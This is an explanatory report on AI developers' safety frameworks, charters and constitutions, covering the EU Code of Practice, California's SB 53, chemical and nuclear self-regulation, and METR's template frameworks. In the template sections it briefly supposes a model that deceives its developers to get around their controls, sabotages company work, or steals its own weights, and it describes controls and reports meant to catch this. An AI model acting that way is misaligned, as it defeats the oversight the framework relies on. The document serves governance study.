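# Template frameworks, charters and constitutions for AI developers, and how far company practice matches them

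## What these documents are and what they are for

The companies that build the most capable AI models (the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) publish documents about how they intend to behave. Some set rules for testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public. Others state the company's mission or describe how it wants its models to act. Nearly all began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union have since given a few of them legal force. Outside research groups also write templates that they hope developers will borrow from. It takes different kinds of evidence to show whether developers borrow from these templates and whether they do what their own documents promise.

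### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and deciding what to do about the results. The oldest is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Anthropic first issued it in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and its board approves them. The policy is a voluntary commitment that binds only Anthropic.

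Other companies followed. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and helped invent this kind of document, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They vary a good deal in strictness. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, but only nine define levels of ability that trigger new safeguards, and only eight give conditions for halting development.

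A template is an example document that a developer may copy or adapt, and it binds nobody until a company adopts it. One such template is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written as if by an imaginary developer and is free for anyone to reuse.

A charter is a short statement of a company's mission and the principles that bind its conduct. OpenAI published one in 2018, pledging that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. The company writes the charter and is bound by it, but the terms are so general that a breach is hard to prove.

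An AI constitution is a public document that sets out how a company wants its models to behave and why. Anthropic has one for Claude, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Such a document describes the model's behaviour, but it commits the company, which promises to train the model to behave that way. When a model departs from its constitution, the company may have ignored the document, or it may have tried and failed to train the model to follow it.

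### How an if-then commitment works

Most safety frameworks are built on if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place before work continues. The level of capability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the 2025 wording that METR reproduces, a model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons, and an undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. The commitment then has five steps.

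1. The company tests the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices with a task. It also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Testers have to work at drawing out everything the model can do (the field calls this elicitation), because a half-hearted test gives a reassuring answer.
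2. Staff judge the result against the threshold. No single score settles the matter. From October 2024 Anthropic's policy required a positive argument that the model was still far enough below the line, in place of tests fixed in advance.
3. If that argument fails, the safeguards fall due. For this threshold they form a package that Anthropic calls ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. It includes classifiers that block weapons-related conversations, vetting for trusted users who need an exemption, payments to people who find ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.
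4. Someone decides whether to proceed. Under version 3.4 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The first version also held a pause commitment, since dropped. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.
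5. The company publishes its reasoning. A system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, comes out with the model. Every three to six months Anthropic also owes the public a risk report, which covers the overall danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead.

Anthropic went through this sequence in May 2025, when it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. The best account of why is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3. By his account, the company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A loss of confidence therefore triggered the safeguards,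 although nobody had shown that the model could help a novice build a weapon. This makes the commitment awkward to check from outside. Anyone can probe whether the classifiers exist, but it is much harder to establish whether the company judged correctly which side of the threshold its model was on, and this is apparently hard for the company too.

OpenAI's framework addresses the same danger in different words. A model reaches the "High" tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a further tier, "Critical", it requires safeguards while the model is still in development. The fixed date matters because otherwise each generation of models would raise the baseline for the next, and the added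 help from any one model would never look large.

### What the frameworks are supposed to achieve

Karnofsky gives three goals for the original effort, speaking for himself and not for METR or Anthropic.

Karnofsky's first aim was to put pressure on the companies. If a company has written that a model with some ability is unsafe without some safeguard, it will try very hard to have the safeguard ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. This can work even if the promise is not absolute. His main example is Anthropic's work on resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks users try to get around a model's restrictions. Besides building good classifiers, Anthropic had to fit them into live products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and have partners who host Claude on other platforms run the same filters. These tasks fell to departments with other priorities, and the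 policy gave them a common target. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have succeeded without a policy very like it, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

He is more doubtful about the policy's effect on security. It did speed up the work, but much of that work went into a few measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, perhaps at the expense of duller, more general precautions. The pressure more or less stopped working at the next level of safeguards. The requirements looked unreachable in the time available, and staff could either try things that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not fall due soon. This is one insider's testimony about his own project, and we cannot know what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Still, he volunteers the failures along with the success, and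 the jailbreak story is specific enough to be believable.

The frameworks were also meant to be a testing ground for regulation. Once several developers use a safeguard, a legislature can require it without being told that it is impossible. The frameworks have served this purpose fairly well. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The topics listed in SB 53 closely resemble METR's list of what companies had already written down: thresholds, security for model weights, internal governance and updates.

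Karnofsky's remaining goal was a shared understanding of the risks. Companies would tie their tests to specific accounts of how a model could cause harm, and people inside and outside the industry would come closer to agreeing on whether a model was dangerous. The ASL-3 episode suggests that this agreement develops slowly. If a developer is still undecided after a randomised trial, publishing a threshold will not bring everyone else to agree.

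He writes that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was "not a core goal". METR's first post on the subject in 2023 already allowed for a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones. A company using the clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Many readers instead saw the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, by letting outsiders compare what a company does with what it wrote and object when the two differ. Karnofsky acknowledges that people who expect companies to do the wrong thing under pressure want to bind them in advance, and he calls this fair as far as it goes. But he worries that, because the field moves fast, a rigid promise may commit a company to something that turns out not to help safety.

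A framework can be judged as pressure on a company or as a commitment by it, and the same facts can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a company promises a safeguard by June and delivers it in August, but would have taken until the following year without the promise. The framework worked as pressure even though the company broke its commitment.

Anthropic has presented accountability as one purpose of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can reasonably check whether the company follows it. The first version contained a promise to pause, and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) listed more "transparency and accountability" among its aims.

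### From voluntary pledges to law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily committed at the White House to test their models before release, protect the weights and share information about risks. These commitments were general and set no capability thresholds. Anthropic set such thresholds two months later in its first Responsible Scaling Policy.

The idea became an international pledge at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, assign responsibility internally and report publicly on its progress. "In the extreme", they promised not to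 develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. Four more companies joined later. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and only ten of the original sixteen companies appear on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

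The European Union started with a law, the AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 10 July, offers them a way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

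That chapter applies to the few providers whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out the chapter's ten commitments. A signatory adopts a safety framework and notifies the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. It identifies and analyses each model's risks, decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and uses that level to decide whether to proceed. Before putting a model on the market, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, and afterwards it reports serious incidents. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories have to publish only summaries of the framework and the reports, and only where necessary.

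Enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The fines are for breaking the Act, which applies whether or not a company has signed the Code. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of complying with the Act.

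Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and risks from the company's internal use of its models. They must review the framework every year and publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

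The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty at up to $1 million per violation, and a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company in this group, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee also noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers must promise in a framework.

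California's SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company write them. Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of the commitments California can enforce.

### Three ways to fall short

Critics who say a company "fails to live up to" its framework may mean several things. The framework may fall short of some stated ideal, which is a content gap, or the company may not do what it promised in the framework, which is a compliance gap. The company may also have changed the framework itself. Such a revision can close a compliance gap by lowering the promise.

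One small episode illustrates all of these. Anthropic's first policy called for a new round of tests every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed on its policy's update page that the latest round had finished three days late, a trivial compliance gap (Anthropic, 2026). That same month it lengthened the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. A five-month wait between rounds, which would have been two months overdue under the old rule, could satisfy the revised policy.

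Whether the document got worse depends on the ideal it is compared with. A grader who thinks dangerous capabilities can appear within weeks will see a wider content gap, while one who cares most about thorough elicitation may side with Anthropic. Neither could tell from the text alone that the tests had run late, which became known only because Anthropic admitted it. An observer who checked only whether Anthropic met its current rule would miss that the rule had changed.

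SB 53 treats these shortfalls unevenly. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine. If it materially changes the framework instead, it must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. A developer whose framework promised little breaks no rule, as long as the framework covers the ten topics.

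## Theory and older industries on why promises and conduct part

Organisations drifted from their own written rules long before AI developers existed. Sociologists have explained why this happens even when nobody sets out to deceive, and economists have a simpler account based on who bears the burden of keeping a promise. The American chemical and nuclear power industries both tried to police themselves after disasters, with very different results.

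### Rules adopted for legitimacy

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because society comes to expect certain departments, programmes and procedures of any responsible organisation. The usual theory had been that companies write rules to coordinate their work. Meyer and Rowan argued that adopting what society expects gives an organisation legitimacy, and with it money and protection from criticism, whether or not the work improves. One of their examples is the economic forecast that reassures a company's investors although nobody inside may read or believe it.

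A general rule may be expensive or pointless to follow in a particular job, but an organisation that dropped it would lose legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan called the usual response decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the rule on paper but doesn't make daily work conform to it. The organisation leaves its goals vague and counts procedures instead of results, as when a hospital records treatments and ignores cure rates. It also avoids inspection, which would expose the gap between the rule and the work. Outsiders often cooperate by accepting the paperwork without checking it. Decoupling doesn't require fraud, since staff may believe in the rules and work hard informally to get good results. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether it is bad for society.

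They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. Customers can tell within days whether an AI model writes good code, but nobody can easily tell whether a safeguard prevented a catastrophe. The theory therefore predicts that developers will manage their products tightly and their safety frameworks loosely. It also predicts that frameworks will look alike while practice varies, that thresholds will be vague, and that companies will report running tests without showing that the risk is low and will be slow to let inspectors in. A framework that made a company do something expensive that it would otherwise have skipped would count against the theory. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks is one such case, according to Karnofsky.

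In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) identified three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from bodies an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next.

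All three pressures apply to AI. California and the EU list topics that a framework must cover, so even companies with little interest in a topic will probably write something about it. Because nobody has a settled way to measure the risks, later frameworks are likely to borrow the thresholds and vocabulary of the first ones. Safety researchers who move between developers, testing organisations and governments probably spread common habits. Timing helps to distinguish legal pressure from copying. The effects of a law should appear around the date it takes effect, whereas copying can start years earlier and may reproduce even the quirks of the original. The theory only explains why frameworks resemble each other, so twelve frameworks with the same headings would be little evidence of whether any of the twelve companies follows its own.

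### Who pays for a pause

A company loses almost nothing when it publishes a promise to pause. It loses sales and leaves computers idle later, when a model has crossed the threshold and is ready to sell. The company bears all of this cost, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk of disaster. If rivals press on with equally dangerous models, much of that risk remains.

Let C be the cost to a company of pausing, d how much its pause lowers the probability of a disaster, and L the loss the company itself would suffer in one. A purely selfish company gains from pausing only if d × L is greater than C. Rivals who carry on make d smaller, and L is capped because a company cannot lose more than it owns, however many other people are hurt. A company may therefore sincerely want every developer to pause but still lose by pausing alone. This is the reasoning behind competitor clauses. The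 problem is also familiar in other industries. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, not just the firm responsible.

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher summarises their reasoning in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and the investors and computing suppliers who provide the money will not tolerate safety promises that cut into returns. Even a company founded out of concern for safety, they argue, must behave like a profit maximiser or lose the resources it needs to keep building leading models.

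The sums have grown since then. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, more than its current annual revenue rate of $81 billion. Anthropic therefore has to grow to meet these commitments, and a long pause would be very hard to afford.

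Hermle and Leicht's prediction has held up fairly well. Nineteen months after they made the prediction, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, though it kept a policy that requires it to test its models and report on them. The prediction is also easy to satisfy, since critics can call almost any later weakening a response to inconvenience.

Pressure can also distort a company's judgement even when its rules stay the same. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog that campaigns on these issues, quotes Karnofsky on the "enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable calls.

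*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* takes a more hopeful view, close to Karnofsky's argument about useful pressure. It argues that these policies speed up the development of safeguards and make a pause more likely if the safeguards are late. It does not treat the policies as a substitute for regulation, partly because some companies will never adopt them voluntarily.

### A $1 million fine against a month's delay

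California's SB 53 adds a financial deterrent of up to $1 million for each violation, but this is very little money for a leading developer. When Gallagher wrote in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. Anthropic reportedly made $16.8 billion from July to September alone (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), and by the end of October its sales were running at about $81 billion a year.

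| Revenue | Per day | Time needed to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million a year, the level above which SB 53's main duties apply | $1.4 million | 17.5 hours |
| $20 billion a year (Anthropic, early 2026) | $55 million | 26 minutes |
| $16.8 billion in one quarter (Anthropic, July to September 2026) | $183 million | 8 minutes |
| $81 billion a year (Anthropic, end of October 2026) | $222 million | 6.5 minutes |

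The table overstates the cost of a delay, because a company that holds back a new model still sells its old ones. If only 5 per cent of revenue depends on having the new model out, a 30-day delay would cost about $333 million at an annual revenue of $81 billion. The state would have to prove more than 330 violations, each fined at the maximum, for the fines to match that cost.

Other consequences could matter far more. If a breach has an even chance of becoming public, exposure would have to cost the company about $665 million to make the 30-day delay the better choice. The company would lose that much if customers who provide 0.8 per cent of its revenue left for a year, or if researchers resigned in protest and set the next model back by two months, assuming the same daily cost of delay. If the breach raised the probability of a disaster by one percentage point, liability alone would justify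 the delay if the company expected to owe about $33 billion after such a disaster.

These inputs are invented, and the results change in proportion to them. With a six-month delay, for example, the company would have to lose about 5 per cent of a year's revenue. Still, losing 0.8 per cent of sales over a safety scandal is quite plausible, so publicity could change a decision that the fine would not. That depends on the chance of exposure. If it is one in fifty instead of one in two, the required loss rises to about $17 billion.

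### Chemicals: a code without inspectors

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded with the Responsible Care programme. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

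The codes prescribed activities but not results. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for instance, but it chose its own target and graded its own progress each year in a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

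In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked, which they could do because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each plant, they added up the releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. They then calculated what a plant of that size and type would normally emit, and used the difference to class the plant as dirty or clean.

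Companies in the programme were dirtier than comparable firms to begin with. This fits economists' worry that poor performers will join voluntary codes to hide among good performers. After 1990, members also cleaned up more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had joined or left, which limited what this test could detect. They were therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not sped up its members' progress.

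Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. Members did improve, and an observer who did not compare them with non-members might well have wrongly credited Responsible Care. Other explanations remain possible. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, and the study did not measure other matters the codes covered, such as emergency planning.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the programme's old codes and added compulsory security measures with outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

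### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led US utilities to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It reported that, around 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at the plant and several more weeks on preparation and review.

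INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer saw the grades too, and charged well-run plants less. INPO also reported serious problems to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

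From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing. The regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

Rees, in *Hostages of each other*, a 1994 book based on more than a hundred interviews, judged the system a surprising success. The oil spill commission agreed, noting that emergency shutdowns had become much rarer and that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. This evidence is weaker than King and Lenox's because every utility took part, which left no non-members to compare, and because the federal regulator was inspecting the same plants at the same time. Some of the improvement would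 probably have happened without INPO.

### What separates the two cases, and where AI falls

Executives in both industries met, compared their performance and pressed laggards to improve. The oil spill commission cites research that credits this peer pressure with whatever success the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had. But nuclear executives saw inspection results, while chemical executives relied on one another's self-assessments. Nuclear laggards also faced higher insurance premiums and a regulator that could close their plants. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders".

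INPO kept its grades secret from the public, so publicity does not explain the difference. This counts against the view that AI companies will behave well if they disclose enough. Disclosure helps when readers can check the claims and act on them, and INPO gave that ability to a small group of people with power over the plant.

AI safety frameworks look more like Responsible Care. Developers choose their own thresholds, largely assess themselves and face small fines. The AI frameworks have one advantage, which is that the first company to adopt one, Anthropic, had a reputation for caution, whereas the chemical programme attracted the dirtier firms. Leading AI developers are also few, like nuclear utilities, and a disaster at one would hurt them all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says utilities submitted to INPO because of this shared exposure.

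The nuclear model would still be hard to copy. Utilities were regulated businesses that hardly competed with one another, so they could lend engineers to inspect each other's plants. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that similar cooperation among oil companies would raise antitrust concerns and could expose company secrets. Both objections apply at least as strongly to AI developers, who are racing to sell similar products. The utilities also acted after an accident that frightened the public and stopped their industry from growing, while AI developers wrote their frameworks without such an accident.

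A regulator could supply some of the outside pressure. The European Commission's new power to evaluate models puts it in a position similar to the nuclear regulator's, but it would lack the performance measures that nuclear inspectors have, such as emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure. An AI inspector can confirm that a company ran its tests and switched on its safeguards, but would struggle, as Anthropic itself has, to determine whether a model is dangerous.

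## Published templates and whether developers copy them

METR has written two template safety frameworks, but no company appears to have adopted either text, and METR recommends neither. The lack of adoption is surprising if, as DiMaggio and Powell argued, organisations copy one another when nobody is sure what works, because the templates are ready-made and free to reuse. The frameworks that companies have published are still quite similar. Most of the similarity probably comes from rivals' frameworks, from an idea that METR helped to spread and, more recently, from the law.

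### METR's example framework

METR released its Example Safety and Security Framework in April 2025 under a Creative Commons Zero licence, which puts a text in the public domain. Any company may copy or change the text without crediting METR.

Most of the content of METR's template comes from the EU's Code of Practice. The first version followed the Code's third draft. When the final Code appeared, METR revised the template to match, removing passages on red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and reducing how much the developer would publish. It also added some requirements, such as a commitment to give evaluators the most capable version of the model. In November 2025 METR added the requirements of California's SB 53, with a new section on reporting the risks of models that a company uses internally. Because the template follows the law, readers can't infer from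 it what METR would want from developers if there were no law.

METR writes in the November version of its template that it does not believe the text is "state-of-the-art" or that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. On its web page *Published company policies*, it calls both of its examples "illustrative only". Companies that sign the EU Code promise to adopt a state-of-the-art framework, so a signatory that copied the template unchanged would be relying on a document that METR does not believe meets that standard.

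The template has eight parts. METR colour-codes the text to show developers which passages come from the EU rules, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

Under the template's section on risk assessment, the developer starts assessing a model when training begins, runs light tests each time the effective computing power behind it doubles, and carries out a full assessment before putting it on the market. It always examines four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each one, it defines at least one risk tier that its models have not yet reached and lists the safeguards required at every tier. If a risk is unacceptable or may soon become so, the developer promises to pause until safeguards have fixed the problem, and METR includes no exception for what rivals do.

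METR's template mixes finished wording with blanks. A model reaches the lower cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours, and the higher tier if it can do the same with forty-hour challenges. METR gives no number for biological weapons. Instead, it names three models whose developers had already switched on safeguards as a precaution (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) and presumes that any model with similar scores on biology tests has reached the tier. The manipulation tier and the forecast of when the developer's models will reach the next tier are just ellipses for the developer to replace. METR also warns that the safeguards it lists may be too weak for their tiers.

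The remaining parts cover safeguards, standards for evaluations, monitoring after release, reports, responsibility, transparency and updates. The strict security rules lapse if anyone can already download a more capable model than the developer's own. A board-level committee meets at least quarterly to oversee risk, and the executive who monitors risk may not also run research or products. The developer reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If a model deceives its developers to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, the developer reports it within fifteen days. Every year the developer also reviews its own conduct and records each time it failed to follow the framework and why, which would be useful to anyone looking for compliance gaps.

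### Working through the AI research tier

A developer that adopted METR's tier for automated AI research would have to test its models against two thresholds. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches the tier if it completes, with 50 per cent reliability, realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or if it makes machine-learning researchers more than twice as fast. To apply the eight-hour test, evaluators time experts on projects of different lengths, give the same projects to the model and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon.

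Suppose a developer had adopted that text, and its newest model has a time horizon of ten hours on such projects. The developer would owe:

1. Security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights, including insiders and the model itself. This is the third of five levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute.
2. Disclosure of the model's research abilities to governments, AI safety organisations and the public, even if only the company's own staff can use the model.
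3. Internal controls, such as logs and checks on changes to code, that limit the model's chances to sabotage important work. The developer also has to attack these controls to see whether they hold.
4. A safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence, that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI progress. A governance board and an outside organisation both have to approve it before staff use the model.
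5. Close monitoring of how fast its AI research is speeding up and, if necessary, an attempt to coordinate a "non-extreme pace". METR does not specify with whom.
6. Monitoring of how customers use the model to speed up AI development elsewhere, before any outside release.
7. A new and higher tier, since the old one no longer lies beyond what its models can do.

The developer must have the security in place and make the disclosure before it begins developing the model. A developer that learned of the ten-hour result only by testing the finished model would already have broken its commitment. The forecasts are meant to prevent this by giving advance warning, which a company that left them blank would not have.

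Three months later METR raised the threshold from eight hours to forty. The same model falls well short of the November threshold, so its developer has no obligations under this tier unless the model more than doubles researchers' speed. In its change log, METR wrote only that it had "more clearly defined" the tiers for loss of control, although it linked to a line-by-line comparison. A company that copied the template in August and again in November would have raised its threshold fivefold, perhaps without noticing.

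METR's November text also raised the security required for models above forty hours to RAND's fourth level, which should protect against routine operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, but it still has the description of the third level beside the new number. In August, METR had cautioned that nobody had yet developed security measures at the fourth level or above. According to GovAI, Anthropic moved that level in February 2026 from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. A developer that adopted the November text and expected to build a model above forty hours would have to reach the fourth level or stop, which is a good reason for a company to write its own tier instead.

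Anthropic and Meta have both done so. GovAI reports that Anthropic's threshold is now a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took effect in April 2026, measures software tasks in hours of human work, but a model that reliably completes two-hour tasks only triggers harder tests. Meta looks for high risk at a later stage, when a model can do research tasks typical of a senior engineer at the company or when AI progress speeds up substantially.

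### A lighter template for smaller developers

METR's other example, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for companies whose models lag behind the best. It is meant to spare them expensive tests until cheap ones give cause for concern. A developer runs its model on public benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and on a few related to biology, hacking and AI research. It may treat the model as safe from catastrophic risk if every score stays below a limit and the model has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, a fuller set of measures takes effect.

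METR's template leaves the limits blank but prints reference scores beside them. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4 per cent. METR suggests setting the limit well below both. A company that set it at 50 per cent would cross it by training a model as good as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. METR's suggested baseline is the best AI of early 2024, so the "pre-frontier" category shrinks each year unless the company updates the numbers, but updating them also makes the rule easier to satisfy.

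The fuller measures require the developer to write a safety case and get a third party to approve it before training a larger model. The developer must repeat its tests whenever effective computing power grows fourfold, and at least every six months. It must halt development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting the tests, that its security matches the model's abilities. An outside organisation must audit its compliance every year. METR cautions that even these measures may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

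### Templates from governments, researchers and industry

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out five days before the first international summit on AI safety and a month after Anthropic's first policy. It offers a "potential menu" of nine processes and doesn't require any combination of them. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", is the if-then commitment under another name, and includes preparations to pause. The document goes further than most company texts in recommending thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. It also recommends that companies tell governments when that happens. The document is partly a record of what developers did, since companies were already using some of the practices on the menu.

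SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades companies' frameworks, proposed its own risk management framework in 2025. It draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where an operator first decides how much risk is tolerable and then chooses safeguards to meet that limit. METR's August template quoted an example of such a limit, which was no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In November METR dropped this and another of its examples for judging overall risk because they seemed not to comply with the EU Code. Unlike a capability threshold alone, a numerical limit on harm would let outsiders debate whether a company's risk estimate is right, but the data for making such estimates are poor.

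Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a framework in 2025 that distinguishes "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, from "red lines" that a model should not cross. By November 2025, few leading Chinese developers had followed with their own document. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a table that compares the EU Code with the policies of eight developers, lists a framework for each of the five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

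The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, issues reports on how to write and apply frameworks. The six members it lists (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all have one. The reports probably spread shared habits, since the companies that write the guidance also use it. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is meant for organisations that deploy AI in their business, so it offers little to copy for a developer deciding when a new model is too dangerous to release.

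### Who copied whom

Two companies' frameworks can resemble each other because both companies used the same template, because one copied the other, or because a law required the same things of both. In August 2024, METR compared three company policies and found that each already combined capability thresholds, tests, safeguards and conditions for halting. By the time METR released its full template in April 2025, Meta and the Emirati company G42 had published frameworks too. The final EU Code and SB 53 came later still, so neither they nor METR's template can have produced the basic design.

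METR's 2023 work on the original idea of responsible scaling policies may have influenced the policies developers wrote. A company writing a policy to meet the Seoul pledge of May 2024 would naturally also have looked at Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had been public for eight months.

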